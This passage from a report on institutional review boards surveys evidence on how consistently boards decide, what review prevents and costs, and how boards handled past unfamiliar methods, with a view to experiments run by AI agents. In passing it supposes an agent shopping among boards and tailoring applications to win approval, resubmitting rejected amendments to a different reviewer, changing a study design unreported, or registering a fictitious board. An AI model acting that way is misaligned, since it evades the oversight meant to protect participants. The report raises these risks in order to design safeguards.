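*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 61 papers on variation between boards, nearly a third of its total. An earlier review, *Differences between research ethics committees* (Edwards, Stone and Swift, 2007), found only five reports out of 26 in which one board approved what another rejected. Abbott and Grady (2011), in another earlier review, found that American boards differ in how they apply the federal rules, how long they take and what they decide.

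Boards therefore seem to agree more often on whether a study may go ahead than on the conditions. But five in 26 is less reassuring if nearly any board would have approved most of those studies. Agreement matters most on doubtful plans, and fewer studies of boards have tested it there.

### Whether the study may go ahead

Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part, according to *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, an appendix to a National Academies report. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, but they did not identify the same deficiencies.

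The chair of one participating board disputed the conclusion that boards needed more regulation and denied that judging scientific design was part of their job. The second objection is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule, which requires boards to check that procedures are consistent with sound research design. An agent can run many badly designed experiments, each of which exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

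In an experiment reported in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues had three boards in one English health region review the same 18 real applications during 2004 and early 2005. For each application, only one board's decision counted. The other two boards received it among their ordinary work, with nothing marking it as a dummy, so they had little reason to treat it differently.

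British boards can give a favourable, unfavourable or provisional opinion, or rule that an application is outside their remit. A provisional opinion means that the board wants changes or more information before it decides. All three boards gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications, usually a provisional opinion. They agreed on five of the six studies that only measured outcomes or processes, but on two of the five that changed patients' care.

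Six of the applications were rejected by at least one board, but only one was rejected by all three. Each of the other five received a provisional opinion from at least one board. A researcher rejected by one board could therefore usually have found another in the same region willing to consider the study with changes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two boards that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the applications. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

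kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the boards would agree by chance, given how often each approves. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two boards each approve 80% of studies. If they decided independently, both would approve 64% and both would reject 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 74%, then kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve, is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

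In the British experiment, each application gives three pairs of boards to compare, for a total of 54 pairs. If the single favourable opinion counts as provisional, as it did in the published analysis, 41 pairs (76%) agree. About 66% would agree by chance, so kappa is about 0.29, which Angell and colleagues call "slight" agreement. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement.

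Kappa is hard to interpret when one decision dominates, because a few disagreements then lower it sharply, but the raw percentage of agreement is a worse measure. One teaching hospital's board, described in *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, approved 92% of 168 new protocols in a year and deferred the rest. Two boards with that record would agree 86% of the time by chance. A high rate of agreement on ordinary studies is therefore weak evidence of how either board would treat an agent that proposes to send unfamiliar messages to patients.

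### One application, many boards

Researchers in the United Kingdom have also sent single applications to larger numbers of boards. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) submitted one protocol to 12 boards whose members did not know that other boards were reviewing it. The trial would compare two common practices, stopping or continuing milk feeds while premature babies have a blood transfusion. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out.

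Nine boards eventually approved the trial, and three rejected it because of the opt-out, which one of them called "recruitment without consent." Special expertise does not explain the split, because the rejections came from one of the six boards designated to review research on children and two of the other six.

Boards also made conflicting requests. One considered the two-page information sheet too long and complex, while another wanted it rewritten to cover everything in the national guidance. Both accepted the sheet after the researchers defended it, so some of the initial disagreement was about changes that neither board considered essential.

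In a different exercise, called Shared Ethical Debate, boards review an application that they know has already been reviewed. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed the minutes of two such exercises. One application was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other was for a study of boxes meant to make it safer for newborns to sleep beside their parents.

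The last column below gives the chance that two boards picked at random from the group would disagree. If every board decided by coin toss, that chance would be about 50%.

| Application | Boards | Decisions | Chance that two boards disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
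| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |

The corresponding figure for the 18 applications in the earlier experiment is 24%. The difference probably comes more from the studies than from the boards, since all three applications in the table contained something contentious. An agent that rewrites its own experiment would be contentious too.

The two debate exercises probably overstate disagreement. The boards could not question the researchers, and Trace and Kolstoe think some decisions would have been different if they had done so. Some boards seemed to overcompensate because they knew it was an exercise, and others made surprisingly few comments. The transfusion trial is better evidence because the boards treated it as a real application and corresponded with the researchers before deciding.

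Trace and Kolstoe also measured whether boards noticed the same issues. They calculated what share of the issues each board raised also came up at more than half of the boards. The average was 23% for the herbal medicine trial, 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the transfusion trial. In the herbal medicine exercise, the boards raised 130 different issues, but only eight came up at more than half of the boards.

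Low scores show that boards notice different things, but the boards with the lowest scores are not necessarily the worst. If only one board out of 15 noticed that an agent's messages could lead patients to double a dose, raising the point would lower that board's score. But many of the less common issues in the herbal medicine exercise were requests to clarify or update documents, so most of the variation probably did not come from boards catching important problems that others missed.

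### Committees that review animal research

The most discouraging results come from animal research. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, asked 50 randomly chosen American committees to each provide three animal behavior protocols they had recently reviewed, then sent every protocol to a second committee. The two committees' decisions on the 150 protocols were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

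*Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a note in the journal Animal Welfare, adds that agreement did not exceed chance for either severe or mild procedures. The second reviews tended to be harsher, but this did not fully explain the low agreement.

The committees also rated particular features of each protocol. Varga (2013) reports in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* that they disagreed significantly on every feature except the pain the animals would probably suffer, the only feature for which they had detailed criteria. Varga also describes an experiment by Rebecca Dresser (1989), in which 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. These committees largely agreed that researchers should reduce pain and distress, but agreed less on how to judge whether the use of animals was justified.

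This suggests that boards would apply some of an agent's limits more consistently than others. Two boards that use the same point system for messages should usually agree on whether a participant has exceeded 30 points, but they may disagree widely on whether 30 is the right limit or whether the study is worth doing.

### The risk category

Boards also put the same study in different risk categories. This matters especially for agents, because the amendment rule does not apply to exempt studies.

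Shah and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards...*, asked 188 US board chairs to classify the risk of procedures on children. US rules distinguish minimal risk, a minor increase over minimal risk, and anything greater. A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs, 81%, considered minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase and 27% more than a minor increase. Two chairs picked at random would have agreed on the skin test's category less than a third of the time.

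The chairs answered the survey individually, and some might have changed their minds after talking with their boards. But a chair can conduct an expedited review alone, so an amendment that one chair considers minor could go to a full meeting at another university.

Boards disagreed about a real study that Green and colleagues (2006) submitted for approval at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* reports that ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky.

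An institution's policy can determine how a study is reviewed before anyone reads the protocol. In the winter of 2002–03, National Academies staff examined the websites of 47 large research universities for the panel report that contains *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. Nine percent of the universities did not allow any research to be exempt and 13% did not allow expedited review, although federal rules permit both. If those policies still applied, a few of these universities would require approval for every change to an experiment, even a harmless online puzzle.

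### Consent forms

Boards that approve the same study may still give participants different protections. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) compared what 16 boards allowed in a trial of two ways to ventilate patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent. Five let researchers obtain consent by telephone, and three let them enroll prisoners.

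Only three of the 16 approved consent forms contained all the basic elements that federal rules require. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The forms' reading levels ranged from eighth grade to above high school level.

All 16 institutions took part in the trial, so the comparison would have missed any board whose refusal kept its institution out. The comparison shows how much boards can differ when they agree on the main decision.

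Boards commonly emphasize consent forms. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), a follow-up to the British experiment with 18 applications, compared the boards' 54 letters. Informed consent was the most common ethical problem in them, ahead of scientific design and the care of participants. The consent form is an odd focus when an agent runs the study, because it can describe only in general terms what the agent will do later.

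### Paperwork and time

Boards in the Veterans Affairs study also differed widely in the work they demanded. Approval took 52 days at the fastest site and 798 at the slowest, with a median of 286. Green and colleagues spent about 4,680 hours of staff time on the process, or roughly 109 per site. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent document.

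Twelve sites asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. A longer or stricter review therefore does not necessarily protect participants better.

British boards were faster and less variable with the transfusion trial, taking 4 to 33 working days from the meeting to the final decision, not counting the time the researchers took to reply. But the replies they required ranged from 164 to 5,227 words. An agent could write either reply in a few minutes, which would save the applicant much of the work but would not make the boards decide any faster.

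The newest comparison here dates from 2017, and American boards have since had to follow a revised Common Rule that exempts more research. No board in these studies reviewed an experiment that an AI agent would design as it went along.

### Whether variation is a good thing

Some bioethicists defend the variation. In Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, Griffen Allen argues that boards should judge risks differently when they serve different people. For example, a treatment that leaves people unable to do strenuous exercise may be worse for soldiers than for elderly patients. Allen also thinks reasonable people can disagree about what counts as minimal risk, and that uniform answers would hide this disagreement instead of resolving it.

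Local knowledge could explain part of what Silverman and colleagues found. A hospital near a prison may need a policy on enrolling prisoners, and a hospital whose patients come from far away may have good reason to accept relatives' consent by telephone. But no local population benefits from a consent form that omits something federal law requires.

The British results are harder to explain this way. The three boards that reviewed the 18 applications served the same region. The transfusion trial was to run nationwide, and the boards that rejected it objected to opt-out consent itself, not to its effect on parents in their area.

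The transfusion trial is a better example of reasonable disagreement. Parents could refuse, and both feeding practices were already in common use. But parents of a very sick baby may not take in what a leaflet says, and their silence is weak evidence that they agree.

That defense does not cover the American boards that approved protocols with serious ethical problems, or the animal committees whose decisions were unrelated to one another. Reasonable people who disagree about hard cases should still agree on easy ones, and so agree more often than chance.

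Angell and colleagues distinguish inconsistency that comes from moral judgments, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from inconsistency that comes from carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest. Telling them apart requires knowing the boards' reasons. Trace and Kolstoe could not determine from the minutes of the herbal medicine exercise why some boards rejected the trial while others with similar discussions gave a provisional opinion.

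Allen wants boards to open their decisions to public comment and routinely review one another's work. This would help with experiments run by agents, because boards have few precedents and could learn from each other's first attempts at setting limits. Allen accepts that some variation comes from ignorance of the rules, and that financial and career pressures could create a market for boards that understate risks.

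### Asking several boards

When boards decide inconsistently, applicants can improve their chances of approval by asking several boards, even if every board acts in good faith. Suppose a laboratory wants its agent to send frightening health warnings to anxious patients, and each board would approve this doubtful plan with probability 0.3. If the laboratory asks five boards that decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one approves is about 83%.

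Real boards are not fully independent, because they follow the same rules and some plans are obviously worse than others. If boards always agreed, asking five would give the same result as asking one. The table compares fully independent boards and boards that always agree with boards whose agreement beyond chance matches that of the three in the British experiment.

| Boards asked | Independent boards (kappa 0) | Kappa of 0.29 | Boards that always agree (kappa 1) |
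|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 65% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% | 30% |

The middle column assumes that how acceptable boards find different plans follows a standard statistical model (a beta distribution), and the kappa value it uses is very uncertain. Still, even with moderate agreement between boards, asking five of them more than doubles the chance of approval.

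The effort of applying deters human researchers from trying one board after another. Few would spend 109 hours on each of five applications when they could redesign the study instead. An agent can adapt an application to five boards' forms in an afternoon, learn from each refusal, and emphasize whatever the next board tends to like.

Something similar can happen within one board when each minor amendment goes to only one reviewer. If one reviewer rejects an agent's amendment, the agent could submit a slightly different version when another reviewer is on duty, unless the board sends every later version to the first reviewer.

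By the same arithmetic, requiring two independent boards to approve a plan can protect participants. The plan for frightening warnings would have a 9% chance of approval instead of 30%, while a sound plan that each board would approve 90% of the time would still have an 81% chance. Reviewing every redesign twice would be intolerably slow, but a laboratory that asks for limits on a whole series would need the second review only once.

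### Rules against shopping for a lenient board

American rules make it harder for researchers at universities to shop for a board than for researchers elsewhere. They cannot simply take a rejected protocol to a board of their choice, because the university has to agree to rely on that board and document the arrangement. University officials can also block a study that a board has approved, but they cannot authorize one without a board's approval.

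When a single board reviews a federally funded study for all its sites, the funding agency either picks that board or approves the lead institution's choice. Having a single board ends disagreements between sites, but it makes the choice of board more important because one lenient decision applies at every site.

The Common Rule does not require applicants to tell a board that another board has refused the same study. In 2002, FDA asked for comments on making sponsors and investigators disclose earlier reviews of research it regulates, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that the problem did not justify a new rule. FDA based that conclusion on how people behaved when every application took a person a long time to write.

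In Britain, official guidance allows researchers to apply to another board after a refusal. Gale and colleagues recommend doing so, with a detailed justification, if a board still refuses after researchers have explained why they consider its concerns unjustified. This is reasonable when the first board was wrong, but someone with a dangerous plan could do the same. In Gale and colleagues' experiment, a researcher refused by one of the 12 boards would have had an 82% chance of approval from another picked at random.

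Applicants would have to give each new board the earlier decisions, the reasons for them and the protocol versions those boards reviewed. This would preserve the right to a second opinion while making it harder to abuse. A shared register of refusals would expose omissions, perhaps with software that recognizes reworded protocols. The case for a register would be stronger if universities adopted IFP's proposal to let researchers choose any qualified board, because the need for university consent is now the main obstacle to shopping for a favorable one.

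A company whose research falls outside the federal rules could still ask ten commercial boards and publicize the one approval.

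## Does ethics review prevent harm, and what does it cost?

Boards that disagree could still protect people if each stopped the worst studies it saw, but it is hard to check whether they do. Suppose a board makes the laboratory that tests explanations of a medicine delete a sentence telling patients to double a missed dose. No patient reads the sentence, so there is no injury to count. Nobody can tell whether the researchers would have caught the mistake themselves, or whether patients would have followed the advice.

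Other safeguards operate alongside ethics review. In a drug trial, the FDA examines the plan, the sponsor's doctors watch the participants, and a monitoring committee may follow the results. If nobody is hurt, any of these safeguards, or the ethics review itself, may have prevented harm. An injury doesn't necessarily mean the review board was wrong to approve the study, because its job is to keep risks reasonable, and some reasonable risks end in injury.

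### What federal agencies have checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that neither OHRP nor FDA had assessed how well boards protect people. GAO's reasons were that nobody has a validated measure, a board's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's, and little money is available for research on the question. The HHS inspector general had recommended work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011.

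About 2,300 boards in the United States review research under HHS or FDA rules, and many answer to both agencies. The agencies inspect boards to see whether they follow the rules.

| | OHRP | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Boards under its oversight | 2,149 | 1,481 |
| Inspections, fiscal years 2010–2021 | 88 | 1,599 |
| Average per year | 7 | 133 |
| Main result | 42% found that a board had broken the rules | 4% led to official action |

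The last row is not evidence that FDA's boards behave better, because FDA's 4% counts only the most serious violations and its inspectors read up to three protocols per visit. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten people who read 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. But OHRP chose two-thirds of its inspections because someone had complained or reported a problem, and over the 12 years it inspected only about 5% of the boards it oversees.

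More inspections would not necessarily show whether ethics review prevents harm. In its warning letters, FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and a board with perfect minutes can still approve a dangerous study.

OHRP asked SACHRP, an advisory committee that HHS has since terminated, how to measure the effectiveness of review boards. SACHRP (2023) recommended using existing standards for now, including inspections, accreditation and staff training, but conceded that these are only proxies. It noted that inspectors tend to check what they can count, such as whether enough members attended, and that FDA is unlikely to cite a board for misjudging risks and benefits. It also warned that boards might focus on whatever the government chose to measure and neglect the rest.

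The committee had the impression that the abuses that led to the creation of review boards had become rarer. It could not say whether the boards were the reason, because investigators had also become better educated and medicine more open. It thought these causes would be difficult to separate without a randomized trial or something similar, and asked for grants to study the problem.

GAO has since marked its recommendation on effectiveness as implemented because HHS consulted the committee and met with experts, although HHS adopted no new measure. The other three recommendations, on inspections and the data behind them, were still open at the last update in December 2025. FDA had calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times the current number. It promised to inspect that often only for independent boards, which are not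 part of a research institution and review about half of the clinical research that FDA regulates. OHRP blamed staff cuts for its slow progress.

### An undercover test

The most direct evidence of what boards miss comes from an undercover test that Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. GAO investigators invented a device that surgeons would leave inside women after an operation to help them heal. They made up a company and a researcher, forged the researcher's medical license, and emailed the protocol to three independent boards.

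One board unanimously approved the protocol after asking for a consent form that a fifth-grader could understand. The board recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe." The investigators had falsely stated that FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check this claim in FDA's public database. It also never asked for the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

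The second board did ask for them. A member of the third called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The danger was partly real, because the investigators had based the device on a product that FDA had taken off the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

Coast IRB, the board that approved the device, said it was the victim of fraud. Applied Clinical Trials reports that Coast complained it had asked for proof of the researcher's license and received a forgery. That is a fair defense for accepting the license, which none of the three boards questioned, but it does not explain the approval. The other two boards received the same kind of false papers and still saw that the protocol lacked evidence of safety.

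Coast, which approved the fake study, was also overseeing about 300 active studies by some 3,000 investigators, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

The test shows that a careful board can recognize a dangerous plan and that a careless one could keep operating, but three boards are too few to show how common careless boards are. One of the three approved the plan, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of boards that would approve it runs from about 1% to 91%. The investigators also chose boards that required little paperwork, which may have made approval more likely.

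In a second test, the investigators registered a fictitious board with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent them a protocol for invasive surgery. HHS officials told them that three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 applications from research institutions a month, and did not check whether the information was true. An AI agent could have registered an invented board in the same way.

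### Injury rates in approved trials

Harm from research is easier to identify in early drug trials on healthy volunteers, because they have no existing illness to confuse the results. A team led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel pooled several hundred such trials run by Pfizer and found 34 serious adverse events (such as a hospital stay or a threat to life) and no deaths among about 11,000 volunteers. Half of the 34 events had nothing to do with the drugs or the study procedures, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service. One volunteer had caught dengue fever. That leaves about one related event for every 650 volunteers.

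This is reassuring about the trials, but it is little evidence that the boards made them safer, because every trial had been approved and there is no unreviewed group for comparison. Companies also start with low doses, exclude people with health problems and keep volunteers under observation. They would have reasons to do so without a board, since a drug that injures volunteers is expensive to develop and may lead to lawsuits.

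Even if unreviewed trials injured twice as many people as reviewed ones, researchers would need about 31,000 volunteers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly a third of the healthy people who join early trials outside cancer research each year.

Smaller datasets have too few serious events to settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* covers 65 trials with 3,194 participants at one British unit. At the rate in the Pfizer trials, a group of that size would have about ten serious events, about five of them related to the research.

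Averages can also hide rare disasters. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes serious events as rare but notes that some drugs have severely poisoned healthy volunteers. A board that prevented one such trial in ten years might do more good than its annual injury figures would show.

### What boards ask researchers to change

Another approach is to read the letters that boards send to applicants and ask what would have happened without those letters. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, cites a study of such letters. We can infer from it that most of the harms boards prevented were fairly minor. Preventing minor harms is still a benefit, and we would expect the prevented harms to be mostly minor if most applications were already reasonably safe.

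A requested change counts as a benefit only if the board was right. Hunter describes a study in five countries in which the New Zealand committee demanded much more than the others. The researchers thought the committee was overzealous, but it may have been the only one to notice the risks. Readers cannot tell from the letters alone which account is correct. Boards are sometimes wrong, as when the twelve Veterans Affairs sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

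The letters also don't show whether a researcher dropped a dangerous idea before applying, or agreed to a change and then ignored it.

### Deaths in approved trials

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medication. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested the safety of a gene therapy and was not expected to benefit him. Doctors infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted severely, and he died four days later.

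A review board had approved the trial, and federal reviewers had examined it too. FDA's investigators later reported that Gelsinger's blood ammonia level before the infusion was above the protocol's limit. They also found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier participants, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after a similar treatment.

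Stricter review of the documents might have corrected the consent form, if the board knew about the monkeys. It could not have prevented the other two failures, because the protocol was already sound on those points. It set an ammonia limit and required reports, but the researchers did not comply.

Kutz describes a death in which the board's own failure was clearer. In 2002, a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure that participants were told about them, a problem it could have found on paper. The lead researcher had also repeatedly left the trial to a man with no license to practice medicine in the United States, but that problem arose in the clinic.

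A third case, the SUPPORT trial, is harder to judge. It ran at 22 US sites between 2004 and 2009 and compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies, both within accepted guidelines. The lower level caused less eye disease, but significantly more of the babies who received it died. According to GAO, OHRP decided in 2013 that the consent form approved at the lead site had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" should mean.

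Better review might have given those parents a better form. But if a board had refused the trial, doctors would not have had its result, which led pediatricians to change their guidelines in favor of more oxygen. Refusing the trial could have protected some babies in it and led to the deaths of others afterward.

These cases prove that approval does not guarantee safety, but they can't show how often approved research kills people, because nobody has a reliable total. Hunter quotes a 2004 complaint that no one could authoritatively say how many Americans took part in research or died because of it. When regulators revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of adverse events, which would have supplied some figures. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that reports from such different studies would be comparable.

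### What review costs

Evidence about costs is not much better. Silberman and Kahn searched for studies of the burden of review and found too little evidence to estimate its size. They note that researchers call review burdensome when it imposes costs without adding protection. Measuring the burden by that definition requires measuring the protection first. For example, an hour spent rewriting a consent form is wasted only if the new form is no better for participants.

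Much of the argument therefore still relies on individual cases. *Science Is the Thing* (2025), for example, uses historical and modern cases to examine how much protection is enough and at what cost. The most striking number in the debate also comes from a single trial.

### The ISIS-2 estimate

In the ISIS-2 trial, which ran in 16 countries from 1985 to 1987, about 17,200 people with heart attacks received streptokinase (which dissolves blood clots), aspirin, both, or neither. The two drugs together cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over the next five weeks by 42%.

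In one trial, British doctors could enroll patients after briefly mentioning that they would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 177 patients a month, the United States 12, and the other countries a combined 322. If the United States had matched Britain's rate, the trial would have finished about eight months earlier.

Hunter sets out how Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, the law professor who wants to abolish boards, turned this delay into a number of deaths. They multiplied four figures:

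deaths = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

In 1987, US hospitals admitted about 760,000 people with heart attacks. An estimated 31% of them were suitable for the treatment, or 19,633 a month. The treatment lowered their death rate by about 5.6 percentage points, and its use rose by about 75 percentage points after the trial. Multiplying the monthly number of suitable patients by these two figures and by eight months gives 6,538 deaths, or slightly more with the rounded figures shown here.

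The result depends most on the delay, as the table shows by changing one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the estimate | Lower and higher values | Deaths with those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8 months | 6 and 20 months | 4,900 and 16,300 |
| Fall in the death rate | 5.6 points | 4.5 and 6.6 points | 5,300 and 7,800 |
| Rise in use | 75 points | 68 and 79 points | 5,900 and 6,900 |

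The 20-month estimate of the delay assumes that the United States could have enrolled as many patients per capita as Britain did. The six-month figure is a cautious estimate by some of the trial's investigators.

Hunter raises three objections. The first is that the delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which researchers owe them whether or not a board insists. This seriously weakens the figure as evidence against prior approval, because none of the eight months was spent waiting for a board to review a protocol. Abolishing boards while keeping the same consent rules would not have shortened the delay. The American consent form may well have been too long for someone having a heart attack, which is a reason to shorten it.

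Hunter estimates the deaths that would result from waiting for approval, using the average time boards took in New South Wales in 2012. That was 77 days, including 32 when the application was back with the researchers. For a treatment as good as this one, the delay comes to 2,087 deaths. The calculation still uses the number of American patients, so it does not estimate deaths in Australia.

Hunter's second objection is that ISIS-2 was exceptional. Most trials do not find a treatment that saves so many people with such a common illness, and delaying a trial of a useless new drug causes no deaths. Across all trials, the average number of deaths from delay would be far lower, though nobody has calculated it.

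The third objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so review hardly reduces the total amount of research. Hunter considers this the most important point, but it is the weakest of the three. If every study takes two months longer, researchers may finish as many studies per year as before, but patients still get each result two months later.

The same is true of an agent that runs other projects while it waits for approval. By the ISIS-2 formula, each month of delay leads to about 820 deaths if the delayed project produces a treatment as effective as the one in ISIS-2. If the project compares reminders to go for a walk, the harm from delay is probably close to zero.

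A fair assessment would compare the lives saved by review with the lives lost to delay. The formula covers only the lives lost to delay, and no comparable formula exists for the lives saved.

### Which harms a written plan reveals

In each case of failed review, some of the danger was visible in documents that a board could have read, and some was not.

| Case | What documents could reveal | What they could not reveal |
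|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy trial, 1999 | Deaths of monkeys missing from the consent form | A participant outside the limits; side effects that researchers had not reported |
| Antipsychotic trial, 2002 | Known side effects that participants had not been told about | An unlicensed man in charge |
| SUPPORT, 2004–2009 | Foreseeable risks missing from the consent form | Which oxygen level would lead to more deaths |
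| Fictitious device, 2009 | No evidence that the device was safe | A convincing forged license |

Prior review is therefore best suited to finding dangerous procedures and poor consent, even when an agent runs the study. A board can see that a protocol lets an agent send patients medical advice that no doctor has checked, or that the consent form omits the fact that software will choose the messages.

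Prior ethics review cannot detect errors that happen after approval. An agent might send an approved message to the wrong list of people, misread a reply about chest pain as a request for more messages, or change the study design without reporting it. Human teams make comparable mistakes, as the Gelsinger case shows.

The agent's log could reveal some of these errors, but only after they had begun. Reviewers may protect more people by spending an hour checking that log than by spending it on a third revision of the consent form, though no study has tested this.

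### How researchers could measure the effect

Mock protocols would be the easiest way to start testing review boards. GAO lists them as one possible measure, along with peer audits and surveys of participants, but notes that few people have studied or adopted any of these. GAO's own undercover test used only one protocol and three boards.

A better version would start with 20 sound protocols for studies run by agents. Researchers would write a second version of each with one serious flaw, such as a message that recommends a double dose, a risk missing from the consent form, or a stopping rule that the agent can edit. Each board would receive one version from each pair, mixed in with its ordinary work. The boards would agree in advance to receive some test protocols during the year without knowing which ones. Their agreement would avoid Coast's complaint of fraud, but knowing about the test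 might make them unusually careful.

The sound versions are necessary because a board that objects to everything would catch every flaw. If boards catch about 70% of the flaws, about 80 independent reviews of flawed protocols would measure that rate to within ten percentage points. Researchers could also hide some flaws in a later amendment and others only in the agent's log, to compare how often boards notice them at each stage.

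This would measure detection. To find out whether participants end up safer, researchers would have to compare studies that get different kinds of review. Withholding review from risky research would be unethical and usually illegal, but many studies don't legally need review by a board, including exempt research and most product tests. Companies and universities could add a review to a randomly chosen half of these, so no participant would lose any protection.

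For studies that do need approval, a trial could compare approval of every redesign with approval of limits, which US boards can already grant.

Serious injuries would be too rare to serve as the main outcome. Researchers could instead ask every participant about distress, unwanted disclosure and whether the study matched what they had agreed to. Assessors who did not know the type of review could also judge a sample of the messages. If 6% of participants reported a problem under one kind of review and 3% under the other, and their answers were independent, a study of about 1,500 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

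People in the same study see similar messages, however, so their answers are not independent. If each study had 200 participants and 2% of the variation in answers came from differences between studies, the trial would need about 7,600 people in 38 studies. An agent that exposes 800 people a day could reach that number in less than ten days, but recruiting 38 laboratories and their boards would take much longer. The trial should also record how long each study waited for approval, so that it measures the delay from review as well as the benefit.

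## How boards have handled unfamiliar methods

Until someone runs a trial of that kind, the best guide to how boards would treat agent-run experiments is how they treated earlier unfamiliar methods. Four cases stand out: a safety checklist in Michigan hospitals, Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions, deliberately flawed patches sent to the Linux project, and AI-written comments on Reddit. The Reddit case is the closest to an agent-run experiment because software wrote the messages that people read.

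### A safety checklist in Michigan hospitals

Doctors give very ill patients drugs and fluids through tubes in large veins, and these tubes can cause deadly blood infections. In the mid-2000s, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues persuaded more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan to follow five already known precautions every time, such as washing hands and removing tubes that patients no longer needed. The study's design was unfamiliar because it changed routine care across a whole state and measured infection rates without enrolling individual patients.

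The Johns Hopkins IRB declared the project exempt from its review. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of tube use to zero within three months, according to results published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2006.

After a complaint, OHRP concluded in 2007 that the project was research on people and that the board should have reviewed it and addressed consent. Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data. The surgeon Atul Gawande and others protested that the regulator was blocking a program that saved lives. In February 2008 OHRP let the work continue, on the grounds that the hospitals were now using the checklist as ordinary care. It added that even the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

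The project was interrupted entirely because people disagreed about which category it belonged to. Nobody in the dispute had identified a danger to a patient. A hospital that used an agent to improve its safety reminders would face the same disagreement repeatedly, because each experiment could both improve care and produce knowledge that other hospitals could use.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

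For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly gloomier ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more cheerful ones. The largest difference was about one word in a thousand.

Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with two academics who had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's IRB considered only the academics' part. It decided that they were not engaged in research on people and that it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had seen results but no data on individuals. As a private company, Facebook had no federal duty to seek review from a board of its own.

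The rules therefore worked as written, and no independent committee reviewed the experiment before it reached Facebook's users. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, and Facebook set up an internal review panel. The company also admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

Nothing prevents the same division of labor with agents. A company could let an agent experiment on its customers and send the results to a university, whose board would be asked to review only the data analysis.

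### Flawed patches for Linux

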